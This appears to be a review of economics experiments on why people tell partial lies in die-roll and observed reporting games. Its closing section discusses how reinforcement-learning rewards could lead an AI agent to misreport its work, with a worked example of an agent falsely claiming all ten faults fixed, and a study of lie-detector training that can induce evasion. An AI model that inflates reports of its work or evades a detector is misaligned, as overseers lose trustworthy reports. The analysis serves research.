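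The extra rolls may also have reduced the fear of being caught. After a single roll, the die under the cup still shows the number that counts, so anyone who lifted the cup could catch a liar, but after three rolls it usually shows a different number. A participant who distrusted the promise of privacy would then feel safer lying, and if questioned, she could say she had mixed up her rolls. This would explain why more rolls led to more lying, but not why people claimed only the best number they had seen when they could have claimed a 6.

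A justification can help a liar both feel honest and look honest to others. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, a review of this research, concludes that people let themselves lie as long as they can do both. A justification may also help when the listener knows about the lie. If people condemn a lie less when the liar actually saw the number she reported, they may also punish it less. Even a liar without a conscience would then have a reason to report a number she had rolled rather than one she had invented.

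## Partial lies when the experimenter can check the truth

In the ordinary die-roll task, researchers infer partial lies from the surplus of second-highest reports. In an observed game, they can count partial lies directly by comparing each report with the actual draw. Being observed also changes a participant's reasons for lying only partially. A student who rolls a 2 might claim 4 francs instead of 5 because a 4 looks innocent, but a 4 looks no better than a 5 to someone who knows she rolled a 2.

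### Why observation divides the explanations

The formula for the image concern includes a fixed lying cost $t$, a lie-size cost $C$ and up to $\alpha$ euros' worth of satisfaction from looking honest. An observer who knows the true outcome $x$ no longer has to estimate how likely a report is to be true, so an honest report earns all of $\alpha$ and a lie earns none of it:

$$
u(r) = r + \alpha \ \text{ if } r = x, \qquad u(r) = r - t - C(|r - x|) \ \text{ if } r \neq x .
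$$

When the experimenter can check the truth, a lie carries a fixed cost of $t + \alpha$ compared with honesty, plus a cost that depends on its size. Because the image concern is now a second fixed cost, it can stop someone from lying but can't make a small lie more attractive than a big one. Wanting to be believed doesn't favor a small lie either, unless the participant expects a bigger lie to bring worse consequences. Otherwise, only the lie-size cost can produce partial lies, and only if each additional point adds more to that cost than the last.

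The table shows what three people would report if they drew a number from 1 to 10 and earned 1 euro per point, with the experimenter able to see the draw.

| True number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 2 euros, image weight of 1.50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Fixed cost of 2 euros, size cost of 0.1 × distance squared | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
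| Size cost of 0.1 × distance squared only | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first person never tells a partial lie. The second and third tell partial lies after low draws, and their claims rise with the number they drew.

The third person also lies after drawing a 9. The first point she adds has the lowest cost, so if she is willing to add several points to a 1, she must be willing to add one point to a 9. In a group of people like her, at least as many would lie after a 9 as after a 1. An observed game can therefore test whether an accelerating cost exists and whether it is enough by itself to explain the results.

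If people care about looking honest, they should also lie less often when the experimenter can check what they drew. A liar who claims 10 keeps some credit for honesty when nobody can check, because other people really did draw a 10, but loses all of it when the experimenter can.

### Numbers, words and shuffled payments

For *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy and colleagues ran three observed games. In Numbers, participants drew a number from 1 to 10 on a computer, which recorded it. They could report any number, and higher reports paid more. In Words, the ten outcomes were Lithuanian words, each with a payment attached. In Numbers Mixed, the outcomes were numbers again, but higher numbers did not always pay more.

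| | Numbers | Words | Numbers Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who lied (%) | 26 | 33 | 27 |
| Liars who claimed the maximum (%) | 68 | 91 | 80 |
| Participants who told a maximal lie (%) | 18 | 30 | 22 |
| Participants who told a partial lie (%) | 8.45 | 2.94 | about 5 |

Most people were honest in all three games, and most liars reported the highest-paying outcome. This is close to what a fixed cost of lying predicts, whether that cost comes from a dislike of lying, a wish to look honest, or both.

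The pattern of lying in Numbers supports the same conclusion. Of the people who saw a 1, 47 percent lied, compared with 5 percent of those who saw a 9. A fixed cost of lying predicts this drop, because someone who saw a 9 has much less to gain. The groups were small, probably around 14 people for each number, so neither percentage is precise. But if people faced only a cost that accelerated with the size of the lie, they would lie at least as often after a 9 as after a 1, and the gap is much too large for that. Any cost that depends on the size of the lie must therefore come on top of a substantial fixed cost.

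Liars' reports also did not vary with their true outcomes, which counts against a lying cost that rises faster as the lie gets larger. In Numbers, people who drew low numbers were the most likely to lie and most liars claimed 10, so many of them must have told very large lies.

About a third of the liars in Numbers passed up money by claiming less than a 10, even though the computer had recorded their true number. A fixed cost of lying and an image concern together predict that nobody would do this.

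### What the words take away

Someone who draws a 2 and reports a 9 has overstated the number by seven. In Words, people draw and report foreign words instead, so a lie has no particular distance from the truth, but it can earn just as much extra money. If people limit their lies because they mind how much money a lie brings in, partial lies should be equally common in both games. If they mind how far the reported number is from the true one, partial lies should largely disappear in Words.

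The share of participants who told a partial lie fell from 8.45 to 2.94 percent, while the share who told a maximal lie rose from 18 to 30 percent. Removing a cost based on distance would produce both changes, because some partial liars would then claim the maximum and some honest people would start to lie.

However, these percentages represent only about 12 partial liars out of 142 participants in Numbers and 3 out of 102 in Words. If partial lying were equally common in both games, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The difference is clearer as a share of liars (32 percent against 9 percent), but that comparison assumes that the same sort of people lied in both games.

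Besides distance, Words removes the visible top of the scale. In Numbers, a participant may feel brazen claiming a 10 but not an 8. None of the ten words stands out like this until the participant looks up what it pays. The drop could therefore reflect reluctance to claim a conspicuous number. That would also explain why partial liars in Numbers did not adjust their claims to what they had drawn, since someone who only avoids the top could claim an 8 or a 9 after any low number.

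The results from Numbers Mixed are inconclusive. Its rate of partial lying falls between those of the other two games, as one might expect if distance matters less when higher numbers no longer mean higher pay. But a cost based on distance would push some participants toward partial lies and others away from them, depending on how far the best-paid number was from the one they drew. Both differences are also small enough to be chance.

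### When nobody can check

Gneezy and colleagues also ran a Basic game in which participants again drew a number and could report any number, but the experimenter could not see the draw. More people lied partially in this game than when the experimenter could verify the outcome. This is consistent with some liars choosing a lower number to look more honest, since that motive disappears when the experimenter can see the number drawn.

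A lie-size cost alone would not produce this difference, because a 2 and a 9 are equally far apart whether or not the experimenter can check the truth. Something besides an internal cost of lying must therefore restrain people in the ordinary task.

Abeler and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Preferences for Truth-telling*. The experimenter could see the true outcome in a treatment with 133 people but not in another with 155. People reported higher outcomes when the experimenter could not see the truth. When the experimenter could see it, nobody claimed less than they had drawn, and about 40 percent of liars told a partial lie.

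The two treatments were part of a larger effort to rule out explanations that each fit the four findings of the meta-study. For each explanation, Abeler and colleagues worked out whether reports should change when the experimenter can see the truth, and whether anyone should then report less than they drew.

| Explanation | Do reports change when the truth is visible? | Does anyone then claim less than they drew? |
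|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of lying only | No | No |
| Direct cost, smaller when others lie | No | No |
| Dislike of earning more or less than others | No | Yes |
| Wish not to look greedy | No | Yes |
| Mistakes in choosing a report | No | Yes |
| Direct cost plus a wish not to be thought a liar | Yes | No |
| Direct cost plus a wish not to seem a dishonest type of person | Yes | Possibly |
| *What happened* | *Yes* | *No* |

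Only the two explanations that combine a direct cost of lying with a concern for reputation match both results. If people care about looking honest, it makes sense that they don't lie downward when the experimenter knows what they drew, because someone who drew the best outcome and claimed less would be seen to have lied.

Only some versions of these explanations can account for the 40 percent of liars who held back. Abeler and colleagues leave the form of the direct cost open and allow it to combine a fixed part with an accelerating one, so their preferred explanation can include partial lies in front of an observer. Khalmetski and Sliwka's model can't, because its direct cost is either fixed or rises by the same amount with each point. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model can't either, because it assumes that shame rises steadily with how much a person seems to have cheated.

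Fries, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) later varied how easily the experimenter could observe the random draw and the report, and confirmed in *Observability and lying* that people cheat less when the draw is more observable. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* reports that the effect of observation is particularly strong online. It compared an ordinary draw on the participant's screen with a version in which participants first chose a colour in their minds, so that no one could identify an individual lie. It warns that, because observation has such a strong effect, other influences on lying are harder to detect in observed games.

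Most of this evidence comes from students and online participants. Bosch-Rosa, Nosenzo and Neyse (2025), in *Observability, Honesty, and the Social Image Costs of Lying*, placed two tasks in a long-running household survey in Germany and varied whether a lie would be observable. Men and people who had lived in East Germany in 1989 differed from other respondents. These differences are hard to reconcile with the assumption, made in several models, that everyone cares equally about looking honest.

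### Could the remaining partial lies be mistakes?

Between a tenth and two fifths of liars in these observed games claimed less than the maximum. These shares are based on very few liars, because observation deters so many people from lying. In Numbers, there were probably about 37 liars, so the true share of partial liars could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half.

Mistakes such as misreading the payments or typing the wrong number may explain some of the partial lies, but probably not all of them. People who make careless mistakes should sometimes report too little, and nobody did in the observable treatment of Abeler and colleagues. Mistakes should also be easier to make with ten unfamiliar words than with ten numbers whose pay rises in order, yet Words had the lowest rate of partial lying. Its three partial liars could easily have been confused about which word paid most, but it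 is hard to believe that four times as many people in Numbers failed to notice that a 10 paid more than a 9.

### Did the liars know that anyone could check?

An experimenter's ability to see the truth changes behavior only if participants believe in it. Someone who draws a number on a laboratory computer may not consider that the computer records it. Others may suspect that it does but doubt that anyone will look. To these people, the game is still partly unobserved, and a lower claim might still protect their image.

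Suppose that, without a check, observers would think a claim of 9 was 90 percent likely to be honest and a claim of 10 only 50 percent likely. By claiming 9 instead of 10, a liar with an image weight of 5 euros would lose 1 euro of pay but gain 2 euros' worth of apparent honesty. If she thinks there is a chance $q$ that nobody will check, her expected gain shrinks to $2q$ euros, so she claims 9 only if she thinks $q$ is more than one half. A slight doubt that anyone will check would not be enough for her, but it could be enough for someone who cared more about their own image.

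Participants can also wrongly believe that the experimenter could catch them lying. *Incentives and cheating* found signs that people fear exposure even in the standard cheating game. If so, some participants in the "unobserved" condition think they might be exposed, and the usual comparison understates how much full observation would change behavior.

Crede and von Bieberstein, in *Reputation and lying aversion in the die roll paradigm*, tried to remove the doubt. In their control treatment, participants rolled a physical die that the experimenter couldn't see. In the other treatment, a computer determined the roll, and the researchers made it common knowledge that they could observe it. Both partial and maximal lies disappeared in this second treatment.

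This suggests that at least some liars in earlier observed games had not fully realized that the experimenter could identify them. But it doesn't show that this doubt caused the partial lies in particular. If only the partial liars had been unsure, the maximal liars should have kept lying once observation was explicit. Instead, every kind of lie vanished, so the result can't show whether people who lie still do so only partially when they are certain of being observed.

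Besides correcting a false belief, an explicit statement about observation could lead participants to think that the experimenter expects honesty, or to worry that a false report will lose them their payment. The treatments also differed in that one used a real die and the other a computer.

In *Honesty & Observability*, Lopez (2024) registered an experiment that would avoid some of these difficulties. Each participant draws an envelope from a folder of ten and reports the number inside for cash. In an ordinary folder, the envelopes contain the numbers from 1 to 10, so the experimenter cannot tell which number the participant drew. In an observable folder, all ten contain the same number. The experimenter records which folder each participant used and so knows the number drawn by anyone with an observable folder. Participants learn in advance what proportion of folders is observable, which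 is 0, 20, 50 or 100 percent depending on the treatment.

The physical task stays the same, but participants are told the probability that their folder is observable instead of having to guess it. If image is the only reason for partial lies, those lies should become less common as the probability rises and stop when it reaches 100 percent. If some people have an accelerating lie-size cost, partial lies should persist even when every folder is observable. The registration set a target of 900 participants and allowed an 80 percent treatment to replace the 20 percent one if early results made that more useful.

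The only available results come from *Honesty and Observability*, a student poster by Voit and Butler on the same project, made while data were still being collected. Participants seemed to lie less under full observation, but they still reported low numbers too rarely and high numbers too often. The maximum payment was 5 dollars, and each step down cost 50 cents. These results are too preliminary to show whether partial lies survive when participants know for certain that the experimenter can see the truth. But they do suggest that an openly announced check need not end all lying, although it did in Crede and von Bieberstein's study.

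The project also includes a treatment in which every folder contains one particular number, so nobody can prove that a report of that number is false. A liar who wants to protect her image might choose it even if another number pays more. A lie-size cost would give her no special reason to choose it, because being impossible to disprove doesn't bring the number closer to the truth.

### A size cost, or a limit people set for themselves

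If doubt doesn't explain all the partial lies, the obvious candidate for the rest is a modest lie-size cost. That cost needs to rise increasingly fast with the size of the lie for only a minority of liars, since most liars in every observed game claimed the maximum. The drop in partial lying from Numbers to Words supports this explanation. The cost would also apply when nobody can check, where wanting to look honest gives liars a further reason to hold back.

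The main evidence against an accelerating size cost is that partial liars' claims in Numbers showed no relationship to their draws. This test is weak because there were only about a dozen partial liars. Only a very strong relationship would be detectable in so small a group, and people with different size costs would stop at different distances from the truth, which would blur the pattern. The lack of a pattern makes it unlikely that everyone has the same accelerating cost, but a few people could still have one.

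Concern about self-image could produce partial lies in two ways. Mazar and her co-authors proposed that people can cheat a little and still feel honest. A person who allows herself three extra points would report three more than she drew, exactly as someone with a sharply accelerating lie-size cost would. Self-image would then be a possible source of the size cost rather than a competing explanation. Alternatively, a person might tell herself that only a real cheat claims the top number. Her claims would then depend on what the top number is and hardly at all on what she drew, which fits Numbers better.

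In an observed game, it is hard to tell whether people limit their lies because of an internal size cost or because they feel shame in front of the experimenter. So far, image has meant the probability that a person seems honest, and by that measure all visible lies look equally bad. But an experimenter may well think worse of someone who turns a 1 into a 10 than of someone who turns it into a 5. If the participant expects this, and each further point would embarrass her more than the last, she has a reason to tell a smaller lie even though she knows he will see it. An internal size cost would have the same effect on her report.

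Making reports anonymous can help separate an internal cost of lying from concern about looking dishonest. A participant can't be embarrassed by a large claim if no one can connect it with her, but an internal cost would still restrain her. Fries and colleagues found that greater anonymity did not change average reports, and the Zurich envelope experiment found no clear change in the share of students who took 4 francs. Both results favour the internal cost as an explanation, though neither experiment followed individual partial liars across conditions.

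## Do liars protect an image or avoid disbelief?

More liars stop short of the highest-paying claim when the experimenter can't see what they drew, so something besides an internal cost of lying must hold them back. They may dislike suspicion itself (an image concern) or what it may lead to (a plausibility concern). In either case, liars should find a claim less attractive if honest people can rarely make it. Experimenters can test this prediction by changing the odds of a draw while keeping the payments the same.

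### Making the top outcome rare

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel did this with their Basic game, in which each number from 1 to 10 had a 10 percent chance. In the Low Probability version the chance of a 10 was only 1 percent.

An example shows how strongly this could affect a liar who wants to look honest. Suppose 1,000 people play for 1 euro per point, everyone would give up 5 euros to look certainly honest instead of certainly dishonest, and 250 people lie in both versions. Suppose also that the numbers below 10 are equally likely. In equilibrium, stepping down from one claim to the next must cost a liar exactly as much in pay as it gains her in apparent honesty. The lies then divide up as follows:

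| False claim | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lies if a 10 has a 10% chance (%) | 0 | 10 | 27 | 62 |
| Share of lies if a 10 has a 1% chance (%) | 8 | 24 | 55 | 12 |

The second version has only ten honest reports of 10, so even 31 false ones make a report of 10 look suspicious, and most liars report 9 instead. A direct cost of lying would give them no reason to switch.

Gneezy and his co-authors also ran a version called 100-States, which made the top outcome rare by using a hundred outcomes instead of ten. The neighbouring outcomes are just as rare, so a liar gains less by claiming one of them instead. If the best outcome still paid 10 euros and each step down paid 10 cents less, the same calculation would put only 9 percent of lies at 100 but 62 percent between 91 and 100, the same share that claimed a 10 in the ten-outcome game. Much of the increase in partial lies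 would come from the finer steps, although liars would also give up more money on average, about 90 cents instead of 50. The Low Probability version is therefore more informative.

Gneezy and his co-authors found that partial lying increased when the top outcome became less likely. Fries describes the result as consistent with the prediction that liars spread over a wider range of claims when the highest one loses credibility. The result supports the idea that liars consider how a claim will look, but it doesn't show whether they care about looking honest for its own sake or about the consequences of being doubted, since a listener who can refuse to pay also has more reason to doubt a rare claim.

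### The same lie at different odds

Abeler and colleagues ran a simpler test with only two payments, one high and one low. Participants drew from an urn and reported which payment they had drawn. In one version the chance of the high payment was 10 percent, and in the other it was 60 percent. The experimenters could not see individual draws, but they could estimate how many people with a low draw had lied. If $p$ is the chance of the high payment and $R$ is the share of participants who claimed it, and everyone with a high draw reported it honestly, then

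$$
\text{share of low drawers who lied} = \frac{R - p}{1 - p} .
$$

The estimate was 39 percent when the high payment was unlikely and 67 percent when it was likely. These figures imply that about 45 percent of participants claimed the high payment in the first version and about 87 percent in the second.

A lying cost that depends only on the truth and the report cannot explain this difference, whether the cost is fixed, rises steadily with the size of the lie or accelerates. Someone who drew the low payment had only one lie available, and its size and gain were the same in both versions. With such a cost, if lying bothered her as much as losing 4 euros at one set of odds, it would bother her just as much at the other, and she would make the same decision. People may differ greatly in how much they mind lying, but two similar groups should contain similar shares of people for whom the lie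 is worthwhile.

Suspicion did differ between the versions. About 22 percent of the people claiming the high payment had drawn it when it was unlikely, compared with about 69 percent when it was likely. A simple image model can reproduce the observed difference in lying from this gap. If the lie gains 10 euros, everyone has an image weight of 7 euros, and fixed lying costs are spread evenly between 0 and 11.70 euros, then suspicion costs a liar about 5.40 euros when the high payment is unlikely and 2.20 euros when it is likely. The remaining gain exceeds the fixed lying cost for 39 percent of low drawers in the first case and 67 percent in the second.

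Those two numbers, 7 and 11.70, could be adjusted to fit two observations, so the match alone proves nothing. To match the observations, a person would have to care about looking honest nearly as much as about the prize, and many people would also have to dislike lying itself.

### Expecting others to lie

If suspicion deters people, they should also lie less when they expect more lying from everyone else. Abeler and colleagues tested this by changing what participants expected others to report while keeping the odds the same. They used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. The share of high reports that participants expected rose from 41 to 62 percent. The share who actually made a high report fell from 55 to 49 percent, as an image concern predicts, but the change was not statistically significant.

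This may still fit the image view, even though lying changed so much in the urn experiment, because the shift in beliefs changes suspicion much less than the shift in odds did. Take an urn with a 10 percent chance of the high payment. If 41 percent of people claim it, about 24 percent of the claims are honest, and if 62 percent claim it, about 16 percent are. With the image weight and lying costs from the example above, that drop would lower the share of high reports by only 4 or 5 percentage points. An experiment would need many participants to distinguish so small an effect from zero.

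The result counts somewhat more against the idea that people simply copy one another. If lying felt more acceptable whenever others did it, high reports should have increased, but they did not. However, people may both find lying more acceptable and worry more about suspicion when others lie, in which case the two effects could cancel out. Fries cites an experiment by Le Maux and colleagues (2021) in which people responded to information about how others had lied, even though the experimenter could see every lie. These people could not hope to be believed, so the information must have affected them in some other way.

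Beliefs may also follow from behavior. Fries reports that Bicchieri and colleagues (2023) found evidence that people choose to believe lying is common because this helps them excuse their own lies. This belief is odd for a liar who worries about being believed, because listeners should trust her claim less if lying is common. Her wish for an excuse seems to outweigh her wish to think she will be believed.

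### Lying to avoid disappointment

Loss aversion could also explain the urn results, even if people don't care how others see them. Loss aversion means that falling short of a reference point hurts more than exceeding it by the same amount pleases. In *Loss aversion and lying behavior*, Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2019) proposed that people lie to avoid such a loss, with the average payment they could expect before the draw as the reference point. A low draw is therefore a bigger loss for someone who had a 60 percent chance of the high payment than for someone who had a 10 percent chance.

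Write $g$ for the difference between the two payments and $\lambda$ for the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. An honest person with a low draw ends up $pg$ below what she expected. If she lies, she ends up $(1-p)g$ above it. Her total benefit from lying is therefore

$$
(1-p)g + \lambda p g .
$$

If the payments differ by 10 euros and losses weigh twice as much as gains, the lie is worth 11 euros to her when the high payment has a 10 percent chance and 16 euros when it has a 60 percent chance. More people would then lie in the second case even if nobody suspected anyone. If fixed lying costs are again spread evenly from zero upward, losses need to weigh about 2.7 times as much as gains to reproduce the 39 and 67 percent. Most estimates of loss aversion are around two, so disappointment could account for most or all of the gap between those percentages.

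Garbarino and colleagues reanalysed earlier results and found strong evidence that people with a bad draw lie more when bad draws are unlikely. They found the same pattern in new experimental work that varied the odds. This work was double-anonymous to remove reputation effects, according to their working paper, *Loss Aversion and lying behavior*. If the odds still matter when a report can't affect anyone's reputation, suspicion is probably not the only reason the odds matter.

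Estimates of lying in such experiments are less exact than they appear, because nobody knows how many participants had a bad draw. Suppose 100 people toss a fair coin and 70 claim heads. If 50 tossed tails, 20 of them lied, or 40 percent. If 45 tossed tails, the figure is 33 percent, and if 55 did, it is 45 percent. Garbarino and colleagues developed a method that estimates the full distribution of dishonesty. The urn estimates have the same uncertainty, although a gap of 28 percentage points is large.

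To separate disappointment from suspicion, an experiment has to change how credible a claim is without changing how much people expect to earn. Feess and Kerzenmacher (2018) nearly did this with a virtual coin toss by varying how many of the losers had the chance to lie. In a hypothetical group of 500 winners and 500 losers, if half the losers can lie and 60 percent of those do, 150 of the 650 winning claims are false, so a winning claim is 77 percent likely to be true. If all the losers can lie and 60 percent do, the figure falls to about 63 percent. People who care about looking honest would then find lying less attractive, and a smaller proportion did lie when more people could.

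Disappointment does not explain that result, since the coin's odds were the same. If participants counted on being able to lie, they would have expected to earn more when more of them had the chance. Admitting to a loss would then have hurt more, so a larger proportion should have lied. The experiment also counts against another possible explanation of the urn results, that people feel an internal discomfort at claiming something improbable, because a winning toss was equally probable throughout.

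Partial lies are also a problem for the disappointment view. In the Low Probability version, with the other nine numbers equally likely, the average honest payment falls only from 5.50 to 5.05 points. Claiming either a 9 or a 10 is enough to avoid disappointment, so the fear of falling short gives liars no reason to forgo the last point. It also can't explain why more people forgo that point when a 10 is rare.

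Loss aversion combined with a steady lie-size cost can produce a kind of partial lie. Suppose that each franc of exaggeration in the Zurich game causes discomfort worth 1.40 francs, and that a franc counts double until a person reaches the expected payment of 2.50. Someone who rolled a zero would then exaggerate up to 3 francs and stop, so there would be too many claims of 3. But in Zurich 12.6 percent of students claimed 3 francs, fewer than honest reporting would give, and the excess was at 4 and 5.

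The disappointment view is therefore strongest at explaining who lies after a bad draw, and weak at explaining how much liars claim. Both motives may be at work in the urn experiment. A direct cost of lying is not enough to explain its results, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from suspicion.

### Who is watching?

Liars may want to appear honest to other people or to themselves. Mazar and her co-authors emphasized self-image. In *The influence of self and social image concerns on lying*, Bašić and Quercia (2022) tried to vary the two concerns separately in two studies with 991 participants in total. The first study used an ordinary die-roll task. One treatment made participants more aware of themselves, and another made them more observable to others. Greater self-awareness did not change over-reporting compared with a control group, but greater observability significantly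 lowered reports.

Unlike in the observed games of the previous section, the die roll here remained private. An onlooker could see the person but could not know whether she was lying, so the lower reports can't come from the certainty of being caught. They could come from embarrassment at being suspected, or from a vague fear that a watched person is easier to call to account.

The second experiment addressed part of this ambiguity. Bašić and Quercia directed some participants' attention to themselves and others' attention to an external observer, without changing who the observers were or what they knew. People lied significantly less when they focused on the observer. Their actual chance of being disbelieved and what an observer could do about it were the same in both conditions, so a person who carefully weighed the consequences of disbelief should have made the same report in each. A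 plausibility concern could still explain the difference if thinking about an observer reminded people of consequences they would otherwise have ignored, but an image concern explains it more directly.

In a 2020 version of the paper, Bašić and Quercia suggested that self-image may matter less than earlier researchers had thought. Their evidence is a treatment that had no effect, but this could also mean that people care about their self-image all the time, so a reminder adds nothing. The failed repetitions of the Ten Commandments exercise could be explained the same way. Still, two attempts to make people more conscious of their own standards have left cheating unchanged, while drawing attention to an outsider reduced it.

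These results seem to conflict with the anonymity experiments. Fries and colleagues found that greater anonymity left average reports unchanged, and Zurich students still claimed 4 francs when nobody could link them to their envelopes. Perhaps a formal promise of anonymity affects people less than the feeling of being looked at. A participant can read that no one will know what she took and still think of the experimenter as she decides. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's idea that people serve as their own audience could also reconcile the results, but it implies that self-awareness should have some effect, and Bašić and Quercia found none.

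The audience's existing opinion of a liar may matter too. In Fries's model, people want to seem honest in character. Observers who already know someone's character learn little from another claim, so that person has less reputation to lose. The model therefore predicts more lying as observers become less uncertain about people's characters. If a liar minds only being suspected of this particular lie, less uncertainty about her character could make her lie more or less. An old friend and a stranger might then restrain her to different degrees even if they suspected her equally. Experiments with anonymous students mostly test how people lie to strangers.

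People sometimes lie to improve their image. In the experiments in *Lying for Image*, participants could lie about their physical strength, everyday preferences such as a favourite colour, season or food, and their favourite American president. Lying could improve how they looked to others or to themselves, but it earned them no money. These image concerns affected their decisions to lie. People may want to appear strong or likeable, which can conflict with wanting to appear honest. A die roll avoids this conflict because a high number doesn't reflect well on the person who rolled it.

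### When the two motives share a formula

Fries compares two kinds of image concern, and his example of the first shows that image and plausibility are hard to separate. He suggests that a taxpayer might avoid any statement that a tax cheat could also have made, so that she doesn't risk an investigation. In this report's terms, that is a plausibility concern, because she avoids suspicion for its possible consequences. His example of a professor and a student raises a similar problem. The student cares what the professor thinks of his character partly because they will deal with each other again and he wants her to trust him.

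The mathematics can be identical. Suppose a listener investigates a claim with a probability equal to her suspicion, $1 - P(r)$, and every investigation costs the claimant $F$ euros in time and trouble. The claim is then worth

$$
r - F\,[1 - P(r)] \;=\; r + F P(r) - F .
$$

This is an image concern with a weight of $F$, apart from the constant $F$ at the end, which doesn't affect any choice. An experiment that varies only the credibility of claims, as the Low Probability version and the urn do, can't distinguish a person who would pay 5 euros to look honest from one who expects an investigation to cost her 5 euros.

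The image and disbelief formulas predict different behavior if investigations reveal the truth and don't burden honest people. Someone who really drew the best outcome could then report it without fearing an investigation, because a check would prove her right. But if she cared about her image before anyone checked, the suspicion would still bother her. Hiding very good luck, as some people did in *Lying to appear honest*, therefore suggests an image concern when a check would be accurate and no burden. Where checks are slow or unreliable, an honest person may hide her luck just to avoid trouble.

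### Equal suspicion without consequences

A cleaner test would keep the observer's suspicion the same but remove every consequence of disbelief. Suppose an observer thinks a claim of 4 euros is 95 percent likely to be honest and a claim of 5 euros only 60 percent likely, and believes claims at those rates. In one version of the game, a disbelieved claim earns nothing. In the other, the observer forms the same opinions, but a computer pays every claim in full. The table shows what each false claim is worth to two people who have already decided to lie.

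| What the liar cares about | Claim | Disbelief cancels payment (euros) | Payment is automatic (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | 4 | **3.80** | 4.00 |
| Pay only | 5 | 3.00 | **5.00** |
| Pay, plus an image weight of 4 euros | 4 | **7.60** | **7.80** |
| Pay, plus an image weight of 4 euros | 5 | 5.40 | 7.40 |

The better claim is in bold. A liar who cares only about pay switches to the maximum once payment is automatic, while one who cares about their image keeps claiming 4. The share of partial liars who switch would show how much of their restraint came from fear of consequences.

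The main difficulty is holding suspicion constant. If disbelief can cancel a payment, fewer people may claim 5, which would make the remaining claims of 5 more credible. An experimenter could address this by giving participants and observers in both versions the same figures from an earlier group, showing how often each claim had been true. The observer would also have to see the participant, or at least know who she was, in both versions. Otherwise the automatic version would remove the audience as well as the consequences of disbelief.

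Anonymous die-roll games with automatic payment are already half of this test, because nobody in them can act on disbelief. If plausibility were the only reason for partial lies, and participants took the rules at face value, the excess of second-highest reports should disappear. The excess appears in almost every treatment with a six-sided die, so a calculated fear of disbelief explains it poorly.

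These games are less informative about image because anonymity weakens both motives at once. If partial lies had disappeared, it would be unclear whether the cause was the lack of consequences or the lack of an audience. Their persistence could reflect an imagined audience, a personal rule against claiming the top amount, or a lie-size cost that rises faster as the lie grows. The evidence that liars respond to credibility supports an image concern as part of the explanation, as does the experiment that shifted attention to an observer.

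Participants may also doubt the rules and fear exposure, as *Incentives and cheating* suggested. Students who take part in many experiments may worry that they will not be invited back after a suspicious report, though the instructions include no such warning. To rule this out, a researcher has to convince participants that being disbelieved won't harm them while keeping them aware that someone may disbelieve them. Bašić and Quercia's second experiment comes closer to this than the anonymous games do, but it shifted participants' attention without changing the consequences of being disbelieved.

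### Why claims for expenses may be different

An employer can ask for a receipt, refuse to pay or dismiss an employee who pads an expense claim, and an insurer has similar powers over a customer who inflates a claim. The contract sets out these consequences, whereas participants in a die-roll game would have to imagine them. In *Nudging enforcers*, the average exaggeration fell by about half when people could revise their die-roll reports under a threat of punishment. Fear of being disbelieved could therefore explain a great deal about the lies people tell an accounts department, even if it explains little about the lies the same people tell in an anonymous laboratory.

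When receipts are easy to submit, a claim without one can also look more suspicious. Fries describes a university that automatically excuses students from an exam if they send a doctor's statement to a central office. Only students who can't get a statement then write to the professor, so she has more reason to doubt them. An insurer who makes it easy to submit proof creates the same problem for an honest customer who has lost her receipt. She might claim less because she doesn't want to look like a cheat (an image concern) or because she wants to avoid a dispute she could lose (a plausibility concern).

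Rules about receipts offer a way to tell the two motives apart outside the laboratory. Suppose a company pays any claim up to 50 euros without a receipt. Employees who fear a check will inflate their claims to 50 but no further. As more of them do this, a claim of exactly 50 becomes the most suspicious. An employee who cares about looking honest should then prefer to claim 43 or 46, even though the company would pay 50 without question.

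Australian laundry deductions clustered at 150 dollars, the most that taxpayers could claim without written evidence. People who inflated their claims to that amount seem to have cared more about avoiding a request for evidence than about looking honest. Claims of 150 dollars had become so suspicious that the tax office complained about them publicly, so anyone who wanted above all to look honest had good reason to choose a less popular number. Most taxpayers never meet the official who reads their return, which may make them more willing to look like everyone else who claimed 150 dollars. An employee whose manager signs each claim in front of her might choose a less suspicious amount.

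## How training could give an AI system each kind of cost

People may hold back from the most profitable lie because lying bothers them or because they care what others think. An AI system's reports can follow the same pattern whether or not it has such feelings. In this section, a feature of training is an analogue of a human cost if it makes a system's reports respond to the size of a lie, to whether anyone can observe the truth, and to prior probability in the way that cost would.

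Developers build a language model by training it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a program that checks the result.

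A person feels the cost of a lie when deciding whether to tell it, whereas a penalty in training works earlier, by changing which answers the system tends to give. Penalties stop when training ends, so the restraint they produced may last as a habit, or it may fail in situations unlike those in training.

### The same penalty for every falsehood

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, has to fix ten faults in a program and report how many it fixed. The grader gives one point of reward for each fault reported and subtracts three points if the number is false. An agent that fixed six faults scores one point more by claiming ten than by telling the truth, while an agent that fixed eight scores one point less. This is the same threshold as in the human case, with reward in place of money. Because the penalty is the same for any false number, an agent that lies scores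 highest by claiming all ten.

If each fault earned two points instead of one, the agent that fixed eight would also score higher by lying. The restraint also weakens when the grader misses some lies. A grader who catches half of them imposes an average penalty of 1.5 points instead of three. Training might also produce a stricter rule than a threshold. If lying never raised the score in any training case, the agent could learn simply to report the truth, and might keep doing so even when a lie would score far higher.

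*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested what happens when training penalizes only the lies that a detector catches. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples, each with an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. They assumed that cheap graders prefer the lie unless the detector flags it, so an undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The detector checked the model's internal activity for signs of deception.

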